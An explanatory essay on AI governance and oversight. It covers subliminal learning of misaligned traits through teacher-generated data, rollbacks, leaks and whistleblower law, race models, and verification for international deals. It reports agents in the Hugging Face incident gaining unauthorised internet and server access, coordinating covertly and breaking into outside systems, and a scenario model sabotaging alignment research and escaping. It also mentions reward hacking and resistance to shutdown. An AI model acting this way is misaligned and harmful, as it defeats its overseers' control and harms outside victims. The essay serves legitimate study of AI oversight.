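A company can delete a model and still keep thousands of documents, programs and training examples that the model wrote. Code from a misaligned model could contain a back door, but engineers can at least look for one. Training data is a less obvious problem, because a new model can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

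Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as owls, and had it generate numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

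In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raises the possibility that the filter missed something. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which ones go with a trait. If that is right, a company can't make such data safe by having people or AIs read through it.

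According to Cloud, training a student to resemble its teacher in one way tends to make it resemble the teacher in others. In the original experiments, this worked mainly when both came from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers adapt into a finished one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. The teacher's numbers carry traces of that direction, but part of the direction is specific to the teacher's base model, so models with a different base pick up less of the trait.

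This matters for rollbacks because a company's models may share a base model. If Agent-4 was built on Agent-2's pretraining, it has the same base model as Safer-1, so any training data it writes for Safer-1 would be especially likely to pass on its traits.

Using a different base model reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama model, from a different developer, had never named cats in 1,000 answers before the training, and afterward it named them in a few percent.

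In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows the share of students that liked the teacher's preferred animal more than every control did, and how much those students typically gained.

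| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer through numbers was therefore usually much weaker between different models, though it still happened more often than chance would explain. In a second method, the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed this way between different models in 26 of 30 pairs of larger models and other families, and in the main comparison, sharing a base did not consistently strengthen the transfer. A company that used a suspect model to guide a new one like this would get little protection from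 choosing a different base. If the suspect model only graded finished answers, the new model would receive much less information, so the result may not apply.

A hidden plan is more complicated than a fondness for bears. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits, using teachers and students with the same base. One teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. After training on number sequences, its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names.

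The French example is more worrying for a rollback, because a tester who never used a woman's name would have found nothing wrong. But the students were always weaker than their teachers, and several results relied on giving the student the teacher's word probabilities as well as its text. Dubiński and colleagues studied these traits as stand-ins for scheming, which is hard to produce and measure reliably, so it is uncertain how well a long-term hidden goal would survive the same process.

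Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues found the effect without LoRA, so avoiding LoRA would not be a reliable safeguard.

A cautious company would discard all the training data that the withdrawn model wrote or selected. If that were too expensive, it could train two copies of the earlier model on the same prompts, one with the withdrawn model's answers and the other with answers from a model it trusted, and compare how they behave. The comparison would reveal only the traits the company tested for.

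### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes, and its staff made the problem worse by going back to an earlier version. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

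Knight had written new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, which still had an old function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new programme started the old function on the eighth server.

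Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. As a result, Power Peg now kept sending orders to the market for customers whose requests had already been filled.

Staff could see that something was wrong but not why. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

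OpenAI had also reverted before it fully understood the cause, and that worked well. The version it restored had been running in much the same surroundings a few days earlier. Knight, however, went back to servers containing code it had not used for nine years, and it had changed both the counter and the meaning of the setting that activated that code. The safety of an earlier version depends on how well it fits the systems around it now.

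OpenBrain was using Agent-3 until recently, so the model should still run. But Agent-4 has been guarding the company's network since September and may have rewritten much of the software that Agent-3 would depend on. OpenBrain would do better to restore that software along with the model, from copies that Agent-4 could not have altered, on computers cut off from the rest of the network. It would have to make those copies before the crisis and keep them out of Agent-4's care.

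Knight's staff also tried to repair the system while it was still trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, and given them time to work out which version was at fault. This is an argument for an AI developer to pause first and choose the replacement model afterwards, even though each week of the pause reduces its lead.

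Knight's software didn't resist being shut down, but a misaligned model might. Even a model that doesn't resist can be hard to stop if the equipment is faulty. During the escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### Copies that stay in use

A developer can search only its own computers for copies of the withdrawn model, and it has to rely on its records to know whether the model was copied elsewhere. In the competing-AIs variant by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has no record of a theft, although a copy of Agent-4 is already in China. The company could meet every other condition for a rollback and still leave its strongest model running there.

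Going back then leaves the developer using a weaker model, perhaps for its own cyberdefence, while the withdrawn one works for somebody else or for itself. The lead calculation leaves out this disadvantage. In the variant, America falls behind China for the first time within weeks of the shutdown. Keeping Agent-4 still wouldn't be sensible, because the copies at OpenBrain have the same goals as the one in China.

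The American government escapes this position by switching to Elara-3. Elaris finished that model before Agent-4 existed, so Agent-4 played no part in its training. Elaris gets most of OpenBrain's compute in addition to its own. It soon runs over 300,000 automated researchers and devotes a fifth of its compute to alignment and control. This option isn't available in *AI 2027*, where Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine OpenBrain's competitors as three to nine months behind instead of one month.

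## What do leaks and public disclosure change?

In the competing-AIs variant, the President can switch from Agent-4 to Elara-3 only because the White House has found out that Agent-4 may be misaligned. In both that variant and *AI 2027*, the public finds out from a newspaper.

### The memo in the *New York Times*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the public first hears of Agent-4 from the October 2027 article. It describes the warning signs the safety team found, and tests showing that the model is extremely good at persuasion and bioweapons work and could do most white-collar jobs. A huge backlash follows, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage it. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments learn that America has been showing them obsolete models. European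 leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

The White House then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. The leak is one of several reasons. The speed of progress had already frightened officials, who also worry about job losses and about how much power one company has. But about 50 officials had access to OpenBrain's secrets in January, and the government set up no committee until the public knew, which suggests that publicity helped prompt the decision.

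Before the leak, the safety team can appeal only to company leaders, who are interested but reluctant. Afterwards, government employees have votes too, but the same leak precedes both of the 6–4 votes, so it doesn't determine their outcome. The leak also lets the White House announce that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight. In the race ending, this announcement probably calms some people while Agent-4 carries on. The alignment team keeps writing urgent memos that autumn, but the company ignores them and nobody leaks them.

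By then, OpenBrain's May firings have removed some of the people who might have leaked a warning. Only ten of the 200 company staff with full access in January work on alignment. But one person is enough to leak a warning. Suppose each of ten researchers has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 65%, and removing half of them lowers it only to 41%. A company that could identify the people most likely to leak would lower it further by removing them, but OpenBrain's firings don't stop the memo from getting out.

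In the variant by the AI Futures Project, the leaked memo also prompts the chief executives of Elaris and NeuroMorph to go ahead with a merger they had been discussing since the summer. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company, and Elara-3 becomes its only flagship model. As a result, a stronger competitor is ready when the President later needs an alternative to Agent-4, though the leaker could hardly have planned this.

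The leak comes too late to prevent the theft, however, because Agent-4 begins its planned escape once the safety team's memo is circulating inside OpenBrain. The memo has apparently reached Agent-4 before reaching anyone willing to shut it down.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

A disclosure can change a decision only if someone inside knows the facts, recognises the danger and has a safe channel for reporting it. People must also believe the message, and it must reach someone with the power to act before it is too late. The leaker in *AI 2027* meets all of these conditions. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows what can happen in a real company.

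Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It was the first public account of a break-in earlier that week, in which an autonomous AI agent system entered part of the company's internal systems and reached some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* explained that the attackers might have used a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

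On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged odd activity on the company's network. Staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped OpenAI make the connection, because staff could compare the odd activity with a known break-in.

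Three days after the statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

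More details came out in stages. On 28 July, OpenAI said that the more capable of the two models was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that the company had deactivated and encrypted the model. The models had also used four accounts on other services. The next day, OpenAI named the outside organisations helping with its review, including METR and Redwood Research. The full report followed on 26 August, five weeks after the first statement, and METR and Redwood published their own findings the same day.

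The August report described how much OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand, which the July statement had not mentioned. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

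People inside OpenAI knew some of the facts more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but they didn't recognize what those facts meant. The staff on call in June saw a security test behaving oddly, and the responders in July saw a compromised server. Someone who had connected these with the May observation would have had much more reason to worry.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak up. OpenAI did pass on one narrow warning quickly when it told the maker of the server software on 6 July about a flaw the agents had used. Security teams report such flaws routinely, but nobody seems to have had an equally familiar procedure for reporting that agents were cooperating without permission.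 OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The company also had trouble being believed, even though it was admitting fault. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An AI developer that confesses to a spectacular hack also advertises its model. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. OpenAI's account was easier to trust than a leaked memo would have been, because the victim had its own evidence and outside reviewers examined the models' behaviour.

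OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, almost a week after Hugging Face was compromised. The disclosure came too late to protect Hugging Face, but in time to affect later models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

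It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done in private. The company began halting the tests and containing the agents before it told the public, so it took those steps because it had discovered the problem. It also had strong internal reasons for the later pauses and new security rules. Publicity probably affected the report more, since OpenAI had promised one and Hugging Face was pressing for it.

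The incident also had a victim outside the company, so it would have become partly public even if OpenAI had stayed silent. By contrast, Agent-4 sabotages alignment research inside OpenBrain, where no outsider would notice. The public would learn about that kind of misalignment only if the company or one of its staff disclosed it.

### What followed in Washington

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example of the danger. But they had written the bill before they could have known about the incident. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement.

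The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems, report serious incidents and preserve the records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, according to an article on Lieu's website.

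According to The Next Web, the government could step in if a model pursued a goal its developers did not intend, hid a capability from its monitors, resisted being shut down, killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company without a kill switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order to use its kill switch could face up to $20 million a day.

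The bill is unusually relevant to the choice in *AI 2027* because Agent-4 would meet the first two conditions before it had hurt anyone, so officials would not need to wait for a disaster. But they would still need to learn of the evidence, and a company that had persuaded itself that the evidence was inconclusive might not report it. The bill also exempts red-team tests in controlled conditions. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so a court might have to decide whether the exemption ends when the model escapes.

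The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it in the last weeks of the current session. Other lawmakers also had text ready. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill on audits and transparency reports that was drawn from the broader Great American AI Act and introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. An incident can move a proposal forward quickly if someone has already written it, as in the competing-AIs variant, where Congress passes a "long-debated" bill after the hospital deaths.

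The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had also begun investigating before OpenAI's July statement, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes its confirmation. In each subpoena, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It also planned to make executives testify.

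Subpoenas can force a company to disclose facts it would rather keep secret, but the FTC's arrived 12 weeks after OpenAI's statement. OpenBrain's committee votes within weeks of the leak, so a subpoena that slow could come too late to inform the vote. The FTC is also looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a company could treat its customers honestly while running a misaligned model for its own research.

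Journalism was faster. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited the report in requesting a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Many of the potential incidents may prove trivial, but the report showed that the summer's disclosures had been incomplete.

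| Response | Before the July announcements | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July | Introduced on 23 July, still not law in late November |
| Bill on audits | Part of the Great American AI Act | Introduced as a separate bill on 23 July |
| FTC investigation | Already under way | Subpoenas on 14 October |
| Lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach | – | A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September |
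| Federal demand for immediate incident reports | – | Announced in October, in response to a separate dispute over Anthropic's use of government systems |

Only the lawsuit clearly would not exist without the incident. The incident gave the two bills and the investigation an example and some urgency. The reporting demand reflects the same safety concern, but a different event prompted it.

### Whom the law protects

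California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 took. These developers may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

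The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

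A member of OpenBrain's alignment team could therefore take the memo to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not protect them if they gave it to the *New York Times*. If the memo were classified, the leaker could also face prosecution. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed something odd, as OpenAI's staff did in May, might not be covered. The law also would do little to prevent OpenBrain's firings, because it forbids punishing people for what they have disclosed, and the fired employees had not yet disclosed anything.

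SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. With Agent-4 speeding up research 50 times, 15 days would be enough for about two years of unaided progress. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met the Act's separate test for deceiving a developer.

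European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers employees, former staff, contractors, shareholders and job applicants who learned of a breach of EU law through their work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The danger condition seems to fit the leak in *AI 2027* well.

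The person would still need reasonable grounds to think the company had broken the law. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a memo about an internal model might describe a serious danger but no breach of the law. Protection also depends on each member state's law, which may not help an employee in San Francisco.

No American federal law gives AI workers comparable protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect current and former staff who report dangers or security lapses to the federal government, including Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage such reports. The bill went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, with only one of the committee's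 23 members as a sponsor, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Like SB 53, it would not protect a leak to the press.

None of these measures has much of a record yet. California's attorney general is due to start publishing annual summaries of employees' reports in 2027, and the European protection has applied to the AI Act for only four months. The best-known case so far depended on neither law. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

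A whistleblower law mainly improves one of the five steps, the safe channel. In an invented example, staff know of a dangerous model 80% of the time, recognise the danger 40% of the time when they know, find a safe channel 30% of the time, are believed 50% of the time and reach someone in time 30% of the time. All five steps then happen in 1.4% of cases. A law that doubled the chance of a safe channel would raise this to 2.9%, and so would training that doubled the chance of recognising the danger. The Hugging Face incident suggests that training deserves at least as much attention. Evaluators inside the company could help with both steps if they had the right to publish.

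### The case against leaks

A leak can make the next warning less likely. After a memo appears in the newspaper, executives have good reason to show the next one to fewer people, or to discourage staff from writing it. Governments can also increase surveillance. In *AI 2027*, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped in August, which catches the last Chinese spy but doesn't prevent the leak two months later. A government embarrassed by that leak might well watch the safety team more closely.

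Leaks can also help thieves. China learns of the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its spy, and the article then confirms the model's existence and capabilities. That could lead China to take greater risks to steal it. But evidence of misalignment doesn't include the model's weights or training methods, so the danger depends heavily on what the leaker hands over.

Security researchers often deal with this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing the details after the maker fixes the flaw. OpenAI did much the same with the server software. This is sensible for a flaw that engineers can repair in days or weeks, but nobody may know how to repair a misaligned model. A company that waited for a fix before telling anyone might lose control of the model first.

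The most serious worry is that publicity could speed up the race. The article in *AI 2027* reports that Agent-4 may be working against its developer, which is a reason to stop, but it also describes astonishing capabilities that give a rival government reason to hurry. The American technology industry and intelligence agencies respond to the backlash by insisting that America is in an arms race it has to win. In the competing-AIs variant, America publishes redacted test results, and DeepCent's misaligned model encourages Chinese experts to doubt them, which suits leaders who already suspect America of seeking global dominance.

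The public reaction in *AI 2027* is still mostly in favor of caution. By November, most Americans want to negotiate with China, but the President refuses. Americans also responded to the Hugging Face incident largely by demanding more control over AI companies, though that incident revealed much less about a rival's lead than the leak about Agent-4 does. A leaker could reduce the danger by handing over the evidence of misalignment and holding back the capability results, but a newspaper would probably want both.

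## Does telling rivals more make the race safer?

A developer that talks to its rivals directly can choose whether to tell them how capable its model is, what danger it has found, or how to make models safer. News of a capable model can make a rival hurry, while news of danger gives it a reason to slow down if it believes the news. A safety method makes it easier for the rival to be careful. One message often includes several of these kinds of information, as OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face did.

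### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

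A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team dislikes losing. The value of e ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − g. Winning is then worth just under s − g to the trailing team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The trailing team therefore accepts second place as long as

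s × (1 − e) ≥ s − g, which simplifies to s ≤ g/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of s = g/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5 and the gap g is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A gap of 0.4 lowers that chance to 20%, and a gap of 0.5 or more lowers it to zero. Making the teams less hostile also helps. With a gap of 0.2, cutting e from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster to 20%, the same as doubling the gap would.

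These units are abstract, so nobody can convert OpenBrain's two-month lead into a level of safety. The formula still explains why the executives in *AI 2027* keep mentioning DeepCent, because a close rival leaves the leader little room for caution even when the leader knows the danger.

### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They assume that each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their equations give these chances of disaster:

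| Dislike of losing (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Once a team learns that it is weak, it has a strong reason to take risks.

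The race can become more dangerous when teams also learn their rival's capability. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. If they know both capabilities, two strong teams will also take risks when their capabilities are close. Close pairs are more common than weak pairs when µ is high, which is why knowing both capabilities roughly doubles the danger in the table when µ is 3.

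Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information about capabilities increases the risk, but they note an exception, which the table's top row illustrates. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, telling each other everything lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, because some weak teams discover that they are too far behind to bother taking risks.

A real company can't choose complete ignorance, because it tests its own models. It can only choose whether to tell its rivals, and they may find out anyway. In *AI 2027*, China has a spy inside OpenBrain for most of the story, so secrecy would mainly keep the public and America's allies uninformed.

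Adding competitors also makes the race more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. This is an argument for mergers like the one between Elaris and NeuroMorph in the competing-AIs variant.

### Races that luck can decide

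In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one country's score is higher than the other's by L, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × L))

where m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a country whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time. As m grows very large, the higher score always wins, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues.

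More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the main simulation, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, sharing information about capabilities made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Below that threshold, sharing still led close rivals to take less care over safety, but this mattered less than its effect on weak countries, which stopped competing so hard.

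The article illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them. America believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961, America had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four, so credible information might have prevented much of the build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites. America, which had not treated its satellite programme as urgent, sped up and launched a satellite four months later.

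Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that countries should be open about their capabilities early in research, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end of the race. Once AI automates AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, so it would plausibly be very decisive. If so, a frank exchange between America and China would do more good years before anyone has a model like Agent-4 than in the month when a committee has to vote on one.

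Another version of the model covers races in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety. Each country then invests less in safety, because its rival gets part of the benefit, and the race becomes more dangerous. This version fits the takeover scenarios better, since DeepCent's misaligned AI is a threat in *AI 2027* even though DeepCent is behind. The leader also has a selfish reason to help its rival with safety.

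### Safety methods and warnings

In both models, a given amount of safety always slows a team by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technology only as a way to make teams less hostile, but a shared method could also reduce how much safety slows a team down. If it halved the slowdown from each unit of safety, the leader could choose a safety level of 2g/e instead of g/e. With a gap of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

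The benefit disappears if the same method also helps the trailing team halve the gap to 0.1. This could easily happen, because some safety research also improves capabilities. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 uses its understanding of its own cognition to turn itself into the smarter and faster Agent-5. A developer would do better to start by sharing methods that give a rival little extra speed, such as tests for deception.

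Both models also assume that every team already knows how much risk it is taking. But a warning could correct a rival that underestimates the danger. In the slowdown ending, however, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick fix that reduces performance only slightly, and China's leaders succumb to wishful thinking and order DeepCent to use one.

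DeepCent therefore believes the warning but can't act on it. Giving DeepCent OpenBrain's training method for Safer-2 might have made America safer than any further evidence about Agent-4 would have. DeepCent would probably still have had to accept a slower model for a while, as OpenBrain did.

### Why the talks fail in December 2027

Neither model lets teams check what a rival says. Teams either know each other's capabilities or they don't, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure, spying and agreements to future research. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, checking is the main obstacle to a mutual slowdown. By December 2027, America and China have equally capable AIs, but the American company OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears that America will soon build an insurmountable lead.

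Diplomats discuss pausing, merging the two countries' research into one project, and creating an international regulator. Both countries have already been working on technology to enforce a deal, and their engineers seem fairly hopeful about it. But neither government is convinced it can guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they agree on nothing. America then tightens its export controls and requires location tracking on all chips.

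China is also considering war. In the race models, a country that discovers it is far behind competes less, because it has little chance of winning. A real government has other options, such as attacking the leading country before the gap widens. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they focus on accidents. Openness about a large lead may therefore calm the race less than their results suggest, particularly if the trailing country expects the winner to dominate it.

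In the competing-AIs variant, many in China read America's test results on Agent-4 as self-serving. That suspicion is reasonable because a country that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger. For example, suppose Chinese experts think there is a 30% chance that such models are dangerous, and expect America to publish alarming results 90% of the time if they are and 60% of the time if they aren't. Seeing alarming results should raise their estimate only to 39%. If they could rerun the tests themselves, and this cut the 60% to 10%, their estimate should rise to 79%.

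### How *AI 2040* tries to do without trust

The deal in *AI 2040* has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat whenever it can. It starts with inspection. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in America, China or countries close to one of the two. The two governments would let these companies sell only to licensed customers and put inspectors in the factories. Most existing chips are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide, and customer records would help inspectors find most of the rest.

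Almost all the chips would then go to licensed datacentres, where each country could audit the other and install monitoring equipment. Neither would need to trust the other's promises, because the equipment would detect a forbidden training run. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

Even if inspection works as planned, inspectors miss about 1.5% of chips, and those become more useful as algorithms improve. Alexander says that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, a deal that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible. Leaders also have to trust the equipment. The governments in *AI 2027* don't, despite their engineers' optimism, but they have only weeks to decide. A deal that starts in 2029 would give inspectors more time to earn leaders' confidence.

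The second part of the deal is total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, explains that nearly everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, would be open to everyone. Anyone could also run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

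METR's experience shows what outsiders currently miss. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to show the companies that each question was clearly linked to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasons in neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. The author's friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Under total transparency, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. A company's competitors would be especially useful inspectors because they have the expertise to recognise a broken rule and a strong motive to report it.

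In the same article, the author concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that America would lose much of its lead over China. The author thinks a narrower system of outside audits is more likely.

Sharing research would also shrink the leader's margin over its rivals, and the race models suggest that a leader with no margin cannot take any safety precautions without falling behind. *AI 2040* avoids this by capping how capable AI may become. Both countries raise the cap together, so a developer gains nothing by cutting corners to get ahead. Without an enforceable cap, sharing research could make the race more dangerous, so the two governments would need working inspections before they began sharing.

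The last part is reversibility, which comes from each country's power to destroy the new datacentres. A government that broke the deal to race would need those datacentres, and the other country could destroy them, so it would gain little. Each country can therefore rely on its own ability to carry out the threat instead of trusting the other's future leaders.

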